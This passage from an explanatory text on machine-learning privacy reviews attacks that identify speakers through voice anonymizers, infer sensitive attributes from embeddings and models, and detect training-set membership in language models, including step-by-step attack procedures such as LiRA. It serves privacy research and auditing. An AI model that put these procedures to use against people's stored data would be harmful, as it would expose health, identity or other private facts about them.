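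The highest score in 2024, an EER of 49.5%, went to a system that transcribed the speech and had a synthetic voice read the transcript. It kept the words well, with a word error rate of 3.75%, but lost most of the emotion. Software identified the right emotion 71% of the time in the original speech and 31% in the new speech, where random guessing among the four options would give 25%. A company studying angry callers would lose much of the information it wanted. The 49.5% was also measured against the 2024 attacker, and the follow-up competition tested this method only in a mixture with another.

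The speaker-recognition tests all used clean recordings of people reading aloud. Telephone noise and overlapping speakers could make the attacker's job harder but could also make the anonymizer fail, so a company would need to run the tests on its own calls.

### What the equal error rate hides

The EER is an average, so it can hide differences between groups. One system in the 2024 challenge had an EER of 34% for women and 20% for men, while another had 24% for women and 37% for men. An overall score could make either system look acceptable to a company whose callers were mostly from the less protected group.

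The equal error rate (EER) also measures the attack at a threshold that few real attackers would choose. At an EER of 35%, the attacker wrongly accepts 35% of different-speaker pairs. An attacker who wants reliable matches can set a much stricter threshold, miss most true matches, and still identify some people with confidence.

In *VoxGuard*, Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) measured this risk by counting how many same-speaker pairs an attacker could find while wrongly accepting only 0.01% of different-speaker pairs. They tested the anonymizer that kept rounded content features and pitch. The attacker retrained a recognizer on altered speech from one collection and used it on another.

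The researchers compared two ways of using several reference recordings of a person. In the first, the attacker averaged the references' embeddings and compared the altered recording with the average. In the second, the attacker compared the altered recording with each reference separately and kept the highest similarity.

| Reference recordings | Method | EER | Same-speaker pairs found at a 0.01% false positive rate |
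|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Average | 36.3% | 0.18% |
| 30 | Closest match | 35.1% | 18.83% |
| 200 | Average | 36.5% | 0.28% |
| 200 | Closest match | 20.8% | 52.82% |

With 30 reference recordings, the averaging and closest-match attacks had almost the same EER, but at the strict threshold the closest-match attack found about 100 times as many true matches. In a test of 100,000 pairs, half of them from the same speaker, the averaging attack would find about 90 true matches for every five false ones, and the closest-match attack about 9,400. Tsaprazlis and colleagues explain that averaging dilutes a strong match with weaker ones. The VoicePrivacy tests also averaged the reference embeddings, so they may have missed this kind of leakage.

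The exact percentages are uncertain because the strict threshold depends on only about five false matches. The paper also does not say whether the reference recordings could include another altered copy of the test recording or a recording from the same session, either of which would make a close match easier to find. The comparison still shows that an EER cannot rule out confident identification of some speakers.

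The 2024 VoicePrivacy test was too small to measure such rare errors well. It had 20,653 different-speaker pairs, so a false positive rate of 0.01% would mean about two false matches. One measure that does not depend on a threshold, *similarity rank disclosure*, estimates how many bits of information about the speaker's identity a comparison reveals. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) applied it to speaker embeddings, pitch and speech sounds from the 2024 systems and found leaks that the EER had missed.

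Tsaprazlis and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could recover gender and accent (North American, British or South Asian) from the anonymized speech. Comparing embeddings by cosine similarity worked little better than guessing. But logistic regression, a simple classifier, separated both gender and accent almost perfectly when trained on the same kind of embeddings. The failure of the similarity comparison was therefore poor evidence that the speech concealed these attributes.

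The paper gives no accuracy figures for this result, and it covers only one anonymizer. The researchers chose replacement voices with particular genders and accents. If those matched the original speakers, the classifier may have detected the new voice's attributes instead of the original speaker's. A test of whether the original attributes survived would have to use replacement voices of a different gender and accent from the speaker's, or choose the voices at random.

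## Inferring sensitive attributes from features and models

In VoxGuard's tests, a simple classifier predicted gender and accent from voice embeddings that had seemed safe in a similarity comparison. The same method can reveal an age group, an ethnicity or an illness from embeddings of text, faces or medical scans. The attacker doesn't need to find the person in another dataset (linkage) or reconstruct the input (inversion), so data that resists both attacks can still reveal something the person never disclosed.

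### Training a classifier on other people's vectors

Suppose someone has stolen the feature table in the disputed phone bill example and wants to know which callers are over 65. The attack has four steps:

1. Collect recordings of other people who have given their ages.
2. Run them through the model that made the stolen vectors.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the age group from a vector.
4. Apply the classifier to each stolen vector.

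This is possible because a network that learns one task also learns to recognize attributes that the task doesn't require, an effect that Song and Shmatikov (2019) called overlearning in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They trained networks on simple tasks, then tried to infer a different attribute from the vector that each network computed just before its answer. The guessing column shows how often an attacker would be right by always choosing the most common value.

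| What the network learned to predict | What the attacker inferred | Guessing | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Gender, from a face (another collection) | Which of 500 people it was | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Age of a tweet's author | Which of 151 authors wrote it | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| Score given in a review | Which of 137 authors wrote it | 15.9% | 33.1% |
| Whether a patient had a raised risk of death | Age group, out of nine | 16.0% | 32.5% |

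The inferred attributes had little statistical connection with the tasks, so the attacker could not simply have worked them out from the network's answers.

Leaving an attribute out of the training data did not help either. When Song and Shmatikov trained the gender network on faces of a single race, the attacker still inferred race from new faces 61–62% of the time. They also tried "censoring", which trains the network to defeat a simulated attacker. This lowered the attacker's accuracy for race from 62.2% to 53.3%, but a second attack, which converted the censored vectors into something like uncensored ones, raised it to 59.4%.

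Recent measurements on medical data show the same effect. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) computed embeddings of brain scans with five public networks, none of which had been trained on these scans or trained to recognize patients or their sex. They then trained a classifier on some patients' embeddings to predict the recorded sex of others. With the most revealing network, the classifier was right 90.9% of the time in a dataset of 150 people and 95.5% in one of 69, compared with 50% for guessing.

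The networks that revealed most about sex differed from those that made patients easiest to link. In the larger dataset, one network's embeddings matched a scan to another scan of the same patient 92% of the time and revealed sex 68% of the time. For another network, the figures were 14% and 86%. A developer who tested only linkage would have chosen the second network and exposed patients' sex.

Even vectors from the same model can differ in what they reveal. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that summarizes hospital notes. They tried to infer each patient's race, as the hospital had recorded it, from each of two vectors that a company might store, the vector for the last input token and the average of the vectors for all the tokens. Accuracy was about 23% with the last-token vector and about 32% with the average, compared with 20% for guessing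 among five equally common groups. Retraining the model to hide race in the last-token vector reduced accuracy on that vector to 20.3%, but accuracy on the average stayed at about 32%. Retraining aimed at the average left accuracy on it at 31%.

With an accuracy of 32%, an attacker could rarely infer a particular patient's race with confidence. But a company that stored the average vector and tested only the last token's vector would have wrongly reported that its vectors revealed nothing about race.

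A test also covers only the attributes that someone thought to include. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* that one person may care most about hiding a health condition and another about hiding political views.

### Asking a model to fill in a missing field

An attacker who has no feature table may still be able to use the trained model. According to *DeSIA* (2025), a paper on attacks against published statistics, the first attribute inference attack on a machine learning model inferred a patient's genetic marker from a model that predicts the right dose of a drug. Fredrikson and colleagues published it in 2014, and the drug was warfarin, a blood thinner. The attacker knows the rest of the patient's record, including the dose, and can query the model. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy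 Risk in Machine Learning*, set out the steps:

1. Complete the record with each possible value of the missing field.
2. Ask the model to predict the dose for each version.
3. Compare each prediction with the dose the patient really takes.
4. Weight each value by how common it is, and choose the likeliest.

For example, a hypothetical patient needs 30 mg a week. The model predicts 31 mg if the patient has the marker and 42 mg if not. Only 30% of patients have the marker, so without the model the attacker would guess that this one doesn't. But if the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 mg, an error of 12 mg is much less likely than one of 1 mg. Combining the likelihoods of these errors with the 30% base rate gives an 88% chance that the patient has the marker.

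Yeom and colleagues also built a different attack that runs a membership test on each completed record and keeps the versions the test flags as training data. It relies on the model having partly memorized the true record. When a model was much more accurate on its training data than on new data, this attack could perform much better than the one by Fredrikson and colleagues.

### The imputation objection

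The warfarin attack would also work on a patient who had never been in the training data, because the link between the gene and the dose holds for patients in general. Statisticians have long used such patterns to fill gaps in surveys, a method called imputation. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) objected that no one had shown earlier attacks to do more than imputation.

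"Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?" tested whether access to a model helps an adversary infer sensitive attributes of people in its training data. It used records of about 925,000 Texas hospital patients and 1.7 million people in US census data, and trained each model on 50,000 records. One adversary had only a separate sample of similar records, and used it to impute the missing attribute from a person's other attributes. Another had the same sample and access to the model. For the hospital patients' ethnicity, imputation was right 72% of the time, the same as always answering "not Hispanic". The best attack that only queried the model was right 74% of the time.

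Jayaraman and Evans also had each adversary choose the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 in the training data, about 28% of whom were Hispanic. They added a white-box attack, which uses the ten neurons in the network whose activity best tracks the attribute. The table shows the share of each adversary's 100 choices that were correct. The two attacks also used the results of imputation.

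| Records in the adversary's own sample | Imputation alone | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An adversary with plenty of similar records gained almost nothing from the model, but one with only 50 records doubled its success by examining the model's internals. Releasing the model would therefore have helped a poorly informed attacker considerably.

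To test whether the model was revealing individual records or general patterns, Jayaraman and Evans retrained it without the records of patients whom the white-box attack exposed and imputation missed, about 39 in an average run. About 23 of the 39 were still exposed, and about 11 other patients became exposed. Differentially private training, which limits the influence of each record, did not noticeably weaken the attack. Both results suggest that the model had mostly learned patterns that many patients share. A few of the 16 or so patients who were no longer exposed may originally have been exposed because their own records were in the training data, but the experiment can't confirm this because retraining also changes a model at random.

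Later work has answered the objection in two ways. Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) argue in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* that imputation looks strong only because researchers give it unrealistically good data. In one of their experiments on census records, 52% of people in the training data had the sensitive value, and two attacks that queried the model were right about 70% of the time. Imputation did worse than both when only 10% or 20% of the people in the attacker's own sample had the value, whatever the sample's size.

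Kabir and colleagues also found that some groups were much more exposed than the average suggested, and that an attacker could find those groups by studying the model's confidence. In those groups, the sensitive attribute correlated most strongly with what the model predicted, so the attack still relied on a population pattern, but within smaller groups. The reply therefore shows that such attacks can be dangerous in practice, but not that the model leaks anyone's own record.

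*A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (2023) tests an attack on artificial records generated to imitate real ones. The test separates what an attacker learns about an individual from what could be inferred from population patterns. The attack recovered secret attributes that those patterns could not have supplied, because the people's records were in the original data. Some attribute inference is therefore more than imputation, which fills in missing values from such patterns, and experiments must distinguish the two.

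### With and without the person's record

The most direct experiment is to remove the person's record, repeat the whole process, and see whether the inference still works. The EDPB's 2026 draft (paragraph 71) suggests this comparison for cases where the software is too opaque for an assessor to trace how someone reached the conclusion. If the original data no longer exists, the assessor can try to show that the conclusion would have followed from general knowledge anyway.

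A footnote states the comparison formally. D is the original data, D′ is the same data without anything about John Smith, and A is the process that turns the data into what the company keeps or releases. If an inference about John Smith works the same way on A(D) and A(D′), it comes from the population. If it works only on A(D), it relies on his data. For a trained model, A is the training process, so A(D) and A(D′) are the models trained with and without his data. Differential privacy turns this comparison into a mathematical guarantee.

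In a hypothetical example, an attacker uses a hospital's model to infer whether each of 1,000 patients smokes. For every patient, an auditor trains one model with that patient's record and one without it, then runs the same attack on both.

| Model | Correct with the record | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 (80%) | 800 (80%) | 0 |
| B | 950 (95%) | 800 (80%) | 150 |
| C | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) | 0 |

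The attack on model A guesses correctly for 80% of patients, but it does just as well when their records are left out of the training data, perhaps because most patients with a certain lung complaint smoke. With model B, including the records cuts the number of wrong guesses from 200 to 50, so at least 150 of the correct guesses depended on the patients' own records. The attack on model C is 95% accurate, the same as on model B, but it relies only on general patterns. An attack's accuracy therefore can't show whether a model leaks individual records unless the auditor also reports the accuracy without those records.

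The totals can mislead too. If model A exposed ten patients through their own records and led the attacker to wrong answers about ten others, the difference in totals would still be zero. An auditor needs to compare the results patient by patient, and to train each model several times to avoid mistaking random variation for a leak.

Training thousands of models is expensive, so researchers use cheaper comparisons. Yeom and colleagues measure an attacker's advantage as

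P(correct | the record was in the training data) − P(correct | it was not)

They also define an alternative, which compares an attacker who has the model with one who doesn't. They prefer the first measure because the alternative also counts general patterns that the model has learned. The two measures can give very different results. For one differentially private model of the hospital data, Jayaraman and Evans found an advantage of 1 percentage point by the first measure and about 22 points when they compared the attack with imputation from 50 records.

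*Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) uses another shortcut, which is to train a second model with identical settings on entirely different data and run the same attack on both. If the attack does better on the first model, that model has probably memorized something. This method needs only one extra model, but it measures leakage across the whole dataset and can't show whose records caused it.

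### When the vector belongs to a known person

The imputation objection is much weaker for stored features than for models. Suppose the telephone company stores a voice embedding under each customer's account number. An employee trains a classifier on recordings of volunteers with and without Parkinson's disease, applies it to one customer's embedding, and concludes that the customer has the disease. The company might object that the classifier was trained only on volunteers, so it revealed nothing about the customer's data.

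That argument is about removing the customer from the wrong dataset. The feature table is the dataset whose anonymity is in question, and the classifier is a tool the employee applies to it. If the company removes the customer's vector from the table, the employee has nothing to run the classifier on and can only guess from how common the disease is. The inference works only with the customer's record, so by the EDPB's comparison it relies on the customer's data.

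An assessor still has to discount what the attacker could have guessed anyway. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) recommends that tests of stored representations measure how much the representation adds to those guesses. Someone who knows a patient's name can usually guess the patient's sex, so a brain scan embedding that reveals sex may add little. An embedding that reveals a diagnosis may add more, because a diagnosis is much harder to guess from a name.

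The classifier can also do harm when it is wrong. If 10 of 1,000 customers have the disease, a classifier that detects nine of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 108 people, 99 of them healthy. The EDPB's draft requires enough confidence in an inference to treat someone differently, so a result this unreliable might not count against the data's anonymity. But an insurer that acted on it anyway would penalize the healthy people along with those who are ill.

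An inference about a particular person is personal data even if it rests only on general patterns. In one of the EDPB's examples, the statement that green is a popular color is anonymous, but if someone concludes from it that Connor likes green, that conclusion is personal data. Anyone who uses a model to infer something about a customer's health is therefore handling personal data, whether or not the model is anonymous.

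As Jayaraman and Evans observe, a person harmed by an inference has no reason to care which kind it was. But the kind of inference affects what can prevent it. Deleting the customer's voice vector stops the employee's attack if no copies remain. If a model has learned a general pattern that reveals the customer's sensitive attribute, removing one record from the training data won't remove the pattern, and only limits on the model or on access to it can help.

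## Membership inference against trained models

Attribute inference can succeed against people whose records the developer never used. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a call transcript, and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it.

Revealing that someone's data was used to train a model is often harmless. Few people would mind if someone discovered that a model had learned from a Wikipedia article they once edited. Membership is sensitive when everyone in the training data has something private in common. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tested the attack on hospital discharge records, where membership reveals that someone has been a patient. Similarly, if a telephone company trained a model only on calls from customers it suspected of fraud, someone with a recording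 of an innocent-sounding call could use the model to learn that the company suspected the caller.

### A game decided by a coin

Researchers define the attack as a game:

1. A trainer takes a record and flips a coin. If it lands heads, the trainer adds the record to the training data. If it lands tails, the trainer leaves it out.
2. The trainer trains the model.
3. The attacker receives the record and access to the model, and guesses how the coin landed.

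If only a coin flip decides whether each record is in the training data (a member) or not (a non-member), an attacker who ignores the model will guess right half the time over many rounds. Any better result must come from the model. To save time, most experiments train one model on a random half of a dataset and have the attacker label every record as a member or non-member.

The simplest attack uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a record. A language model has a low loss on a text if it gives each successive word a high probability. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so the attacker guesses that every record with a loss below some threshold is a member. But some records are easier to predict than others, whether or not they were in the training data. A request to check an account balance will have a low loss in almost any customer service model, while an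 unusual complaint may have a high loss even if the model trained on it.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose an attacker faces 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, identifies 100 of the members with certainty, and guesses the rest by flipping a coin. The attacker gets those 100 right, along with about half of the other 19,900, for an accuracy of 50.25%. That is barely better than chance, but 100 people have lost their privacy. An attack that was right 50.25% of the time about each person would have the same accuracy but would expose nobody with any confidence.

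Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested the loss attack, which treats a lower loss as stronger evidence that an example was in the training data. Against an image classifier, the attack was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, only 48% were members. The attack therefore could not confidently identify members of the training data, although it was good at recognizing some non-members.

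Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate (TPR) at a low false positive rate (FPR). The tester sets a threshold at which the attack wrongly flags, for example, 0.1% of non-members, then measures the share of members it flags. With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, ten non-members would be wrongly flagged. Random guessing would also flag about ten members, a TPR of 0.1%, whereas an attack that gives its highest scores to 100 members would have a TPR of at least 1%. VoxGuard applied the same idea to voices, and auditors of differential privacy use the two rates to estimate epsilon.

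Many papers also report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC is also an average, so it can hide the same problem. It would be only about 0.505 for the attack that exposes 100 people.

As with voice matching, most of the records an attack flags as training data can be false positives, even at a low false positive rate, if only a small share of the records tested were in the training data.

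### The likelihood-ratio attack

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues developed, allows for the fact that some records are easier to predict than others. For an image classifier, it works as follows:

1. The attacker trains many reference models on random samples of similar data, so that half of them include the target record and half do not.
2. The attacker asks each reference model for its confidence *p* in the record's correct label, and converts it to a score, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). These scores roughly follow a bell curve.
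3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the record, and another to the scores from models trained without it.
4. The attacker gets the target model's score and divides its likelihood under the "with" curve by its likelihood under the "without" curve.
5. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the attacker guesses that the record is a member. A higher threshold gives fewer false positives.

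Suppose the reference models trained without a certain photograph have an average score of 1 (a confidence of about 73%), and those trained with it have an average score of 3 (about 95%). Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model's score is 3, the ratio is e², so this score is about 7.4 times as likely if the photograph was in the target model's training data as if it was not.

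That isn't enough for an attacker who wants to flag only 0.1% of non-members. If every photograph behaved like this one, the threshold would have to be about 65, and the attack would find about 14% of members.

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with the loss attack on two image datasets and one dataset of Wikipedia text, using 256 reference models for each.

| Training data | Accuracy, loss attack | Accuracy, LiRA | TPR at 0.1% FPR, loss attack | TPR at 0.1% FPR, LiRA |
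|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 59.4% | 63.8% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 78.0% | 82.6% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| WikiText-103 | 50.0% | 65.6% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

On the images, the two attacks differed by less than five percentage points in accuracy, but only LiRA confidently identified any members.

Training hundreds of reference models is practical when each takes a few minutes, as the CIFAR models did. The same set can be used to test many records. In a version that needs less computation, the attacker trains only models without the target record and checks whether the target model's score is unusually high for a non-member. At an FPR of 0.1%, this version's TPR was at most 20% lower than full LiRA's.

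RMIA, an attack that Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023) present in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, can work with a single reference model. It compares the target record *x* with many random records *z* from the same population:

LR(x, z) = [p_target(x) / p_ref(x)] / [p_target(z) / p_ref(z)]

Here p_target is the probability that the target model gives to the correct answer for a record, and p_ref is the average of that probability across the reference models. RMIA's score for *x* is the share of random records *z* for which LR is at least a chosen threshold, such as 1. If the target model is better overall than the reference models, its probabilities rise for both *x* and *z*, and the division largely cancels the increase. With one reference model on CIFAR-100, RMIA had an AUC at least 25% higher than LiRA's.

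A developer can also look for warning signs without running an attack. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's success is strongly related to the ratio between a model's loss on new data and its loss on training data. Monitoring this ratio takes little compute, but the ratio is an average, so it can't show whose records are exposed.

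### Pre-trained language models

Developers first train a language model on a very large, general collection of text, a stage called pre-training. In 2024, membership attacks on pre-training data mostly failed. Duan, Suri and colleagues tested five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). The AUC stayed below 0.6 on every kind of text except computer code.

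One reason was that the developers had trained on a huge amount of text and used most of it about once, so each document had little effect on the model. Another was that non-members often shared text with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members also appeared in the training data.

This overlap also makes it unclear what should count as a member. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in a member, the attacks often confidently classified the edited text as a non-member. That is technically correct, since the edited text was not in the training data, but a model that has memorized the original would reveal nearly the same information about a person.

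None of these attacks used reference models trained for the purpose, so they might have failed because their methods were weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by pre-training more than 4,000 models on web text. They used each text once, as developers of large models often do, and attacked models of several sizes with LiRA, using 128 reference models each time.

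| Parameters in the target model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA did clearly better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable, though in these tests they were trained on proportionally more text. When Hayes and colleagues kept the amount of text fixed, larger models were more vulnerable.

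Training on the same text more than once also increased the leakage. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. For a 140-million-parameter model trained ten times on the same text, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

Even LiRA's most confident predictions were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts it rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 713 were. The model was also very unlikely to reproduce any of those 713. Given the first 50 tokens of the easiest one to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50. Membership inference and extraction therefore need separate tests.

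In the same experiments, RMIA did better than LiRA with 4 reference models and about as well with 16, but LiRA did better with more than 16. With 64, LiRA's AUC was 0.678 and RMIA's was 0.658.

Later tests on larger models found that exposure depends heavily on the kind of text. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and public training data. The tests covered pre-training and the later stages, and the best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68. One of these, also among the simplest, divides the model's loss on a text by the text's size when compressed with zlib.

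However, the more effective attacks had an average AUC of 0.86 on three sets of mathematics problems written or collected specially for training, and 0.59 on everything else. On one set, GSM8K, the zlib attack reached 0.99 against the largest model. Repetition did not explain the difference, because some web pages appeared in the training data more often than the mathematics problems and were still harder to detect. A company that trains on thousands of short, uniformly styled customer questions can't assume they are as hard to detect as ordinary web pages.

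### Fine-tuned language models

Companies often fine-tune a pre-trained model, which means training it further on their own data. The *Call2Instruct* pipeline fine-tuned Llama 2 on customer calls. Each record has more influence in fine-tuning than in pre-training because the dataset is much smaller and the developer may go through it several times. The attacker may also have an excellent reference model, because the original model is often public.

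Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare a fine-tuned model's predictions for each token in a text with those of the same model before fine-tuning. They keep only the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts incorrectly, because training has much less left to change where the model already predicts correctly. The score is P/N, where P is the sum of all increases in the correct token's log-probability after fine-tuning at these positions, and N is the sum of all decreases. If the developer trained on the text, training raised these probabilities, even where it did not raise them enough to make the correct token the top prediction.

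The attack runs each model once per text and requires no training. Ilić and colleagues tested it on 10,000 news extracts that were used for fine-tuning and 10,000 that were not. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the model's weights, with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights.

| Model | Fine-tuning | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
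| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Full | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | LoRA | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | Full | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | LoRA | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | Full | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | LoRA | 17.6% | 4.3% |

With full fine-tuning, the attack identified nearly every member of the Llama 2 training set with very few mistakes. LoRA made the attack much less successful, but it is not a reliable defense. On a different news dataset, the attack found 46.7% of the texts used to fine-tune Llama 2 with LoRA, at a false positive rate of 1%. Ilić and colleagues also tested only one LoRA configuration.

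Access to the original model also helps attackers against fine-tuned diffusion language models, which can fill in many missing tokens at once. In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) attacked two such models. Their attack had average AUCs of 0.902 and 0.942 with the original model as a reference, and 0.609 and 0.638 without it. Attackers have access to this reference when a company fine-tunes a public model.

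### Many records from one person

A membership inference test on single calls can understate the risk to customers with many calls, because an attacker can combine the scores from all of a customer's calls. Suppose members' scores are on average a quarter of a standard deviation higher than non-members'. The AUC would be only 0.57 for one call, but averaging the scores would raise it to 0.73 for twelve calls and 0.96 for 100 if the errors in the scores were independent. The gain would be smaller in practice because a real customer's calls resemble one another.

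Attacks on some models have successfully detected whether a particular person's data was used in training. *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, describes an attack by Song and Shmatikov that detects whether a user's texts were in the training data with only a few queries and without the model's confidence values. But the language models they attacked were small and of an older type, so the result may not apply to current ones.

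Attackers can also combine evidence from the many passages of a long document. In 2023, researchers attacked OpenLLaMA, an open language model, and reported identifying 18.8% of the books in its training data at a false positive rate of 1%. But their success may have had little to do with the model, because the books they used as non-members differed from the members in ways that anyone could detect without using it.

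### When the members look different

The coin flip in the membership game ensures that members and non-members are alike before training. Researchers studying a finished model often lack a random set of texts that the developer held back, so they look for non-members afterward. If these differ from the members in date, topic or style, an attack can succeed by recognizing the difference, even if the model has memorized nothing.

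In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested this with "blind" attacks, which use only the texts and never query the model. On all eight published test sets they examined, a blind attack beat the best reported attack on a model. The table gives the true positive rates for four of the sets.

| Members and non-members | FPR | Best attack on a model | Blind attack |
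|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages on events before 2017, and after 2023 | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Books from Project Gutenberg | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Research papers from before March 2023, and from that month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research papers from February 2023, and from March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

For the Wikipedia pages, a program that only looked for dates found 52.3% of members, more than the best real attack. For the older research papers, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. Even a gap of one month left clues. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a term from a conference deadline that month.

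*FiMMIA* (2025) reports that most of the recent text and image test sets it examined still have severe differences between members and non-members.

A poor comparison group can also make a model look safer than it is. Shi and colleagues repeated their OLMo 2 tests without matching members and non-members for quality, date and wording. On one collection of mathematical web pages, dropping the matching raised the AUC of an attack based on the model's loss by 0.29 and lowered the zlib attack's AUC by 0.31. A developer who ran only the zlib attack could have mistaken the lower AUC for evidence of privacy.

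Researchers sometimes remove non-members that overlap with the training data, but this makes the remaining ones unusually distinctive. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a blind classifier achieved an AUC of 0.86 after such filtering.

Wang and colleagues' own solution uses a copy of the model saved partway through training. Texts the developer had already used are members, and texts it had not yet reached are non-members. Because the developer had shuffled the order, the two groups should be alike, and blind classifiers did no better than guessing. Six published attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly above chance. This supports the discouraging results of 2024, but Wang and colleagues lacked the resources to include an attack like the one by Hayes and colleagues.

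### Proving that a company used someone's data

Authors and publishers have tried to use membership inference to show that a company trained on their work. They might point to a model's unusually low loss on an article. To prove their claim, they must show how often the same test would give a positive result for a model trained without the article.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that outsiders can't establish a membership test's false positive rate for a commercial model, which is how often the test would wrongly identify an article as training data. They would have to retrain the model without the article, but they don't know the rest of the training data or the exact method, and retraining would be too expensive.

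The available substitutes don't solve the problem. Articles published after the company collected its data differ in date from those it collected. Articles from just before and after the cutoff are more alike, but the stated cutoff may be inaccurate, and the company may have last collected from that publisher well before then.

An author might instead compare a published text with unpublished drafts, but publication also changes the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that J. K. Rowling chose Harry Potter's name at random and could equally have picked Leo Osborne. A model might assign the published name a much higher probability even if its developer had removed every copy of the books, because reviews, fan sites and encyclopedias all mention Harry Potter.

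Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members as members when they closely resemble a member. A company accused of training on particular data could use these errors to challenge the evidence in court.

Zhang and colleagues suggest three sounder methods. First, a publisher could choose one of 1,000 random strings and hide it in an article before posting it. If the developer did not train on the article, the model has at most a 1% chance of ranking that string among the ten most probable of the 1,000. This works only if the string doesn't affect anything else in the training data. Second, a publisher could watermark the article with a secret statistical pattern of word choices and test the model for that pattern. The third method is to get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage, which would be extremely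 unlikely if the developer had never trained on the passage.

A developer is much better placed than an outsider to test its own model, because it knows what it trained on and can set aside a random group of records before training begins. It can then measure the false positive rate by counting how often the test wrongly identifies those records as training data. If an outsider can't measure this rate, there is good reason to doubt its accusation, but a developer can't reasonably use the same problem as an excuse for not testing its own model.

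### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack is informative if the attacker had every realistic advantage. If LiRA finds little when the tester knows the training data and can train 128 reference models, an outsider with fewer resources will probably find little too.

When a weak attack fails, that is only weak evidence that a model doesn't leak its training data. In one test on a fully fine-tuned GPT-2, Ilić and colleagues identified 4.1% of training-set members with the loss attack, 17.5% with the best earlier method and 66.3% with their own, all at a false positive rate of 1%. A developer who had tried only the loss attack would have badly underestimated the leak.

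The result also applies only to the model that the tester attacked. A failed attack on a pre-trained model doesn't cover the data a company later adds by fine-tuning, a test after LoRA doesn't cover a fully fine-tuned version, and neither test covers the feature table.

Finally, the test may be too small to find the few people who are exposed. Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 randomly chosen members at a strict threshold and detects none. The tester can be 95% confident that the same attack would detect fewer than 0.3% of all members. If the training data covers a million people, the attack could still detect almost 3,000 of them.

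## Adding noise to features and to training

To stop these attacks, a developer can scramble the features, add noise to them, or change how the model trains. Many of these protections have no proof that they work, and researchers have broken several. Differential privacy (DP) also adds noise, but it sets a calculated limit on what any attacker can learn.

### How InstaHide failed

InstaHide, a method from 2020, scrambles images so that a developer can train a classifier on the scrambled copies. The strongest version mixes two private images with four public ones:

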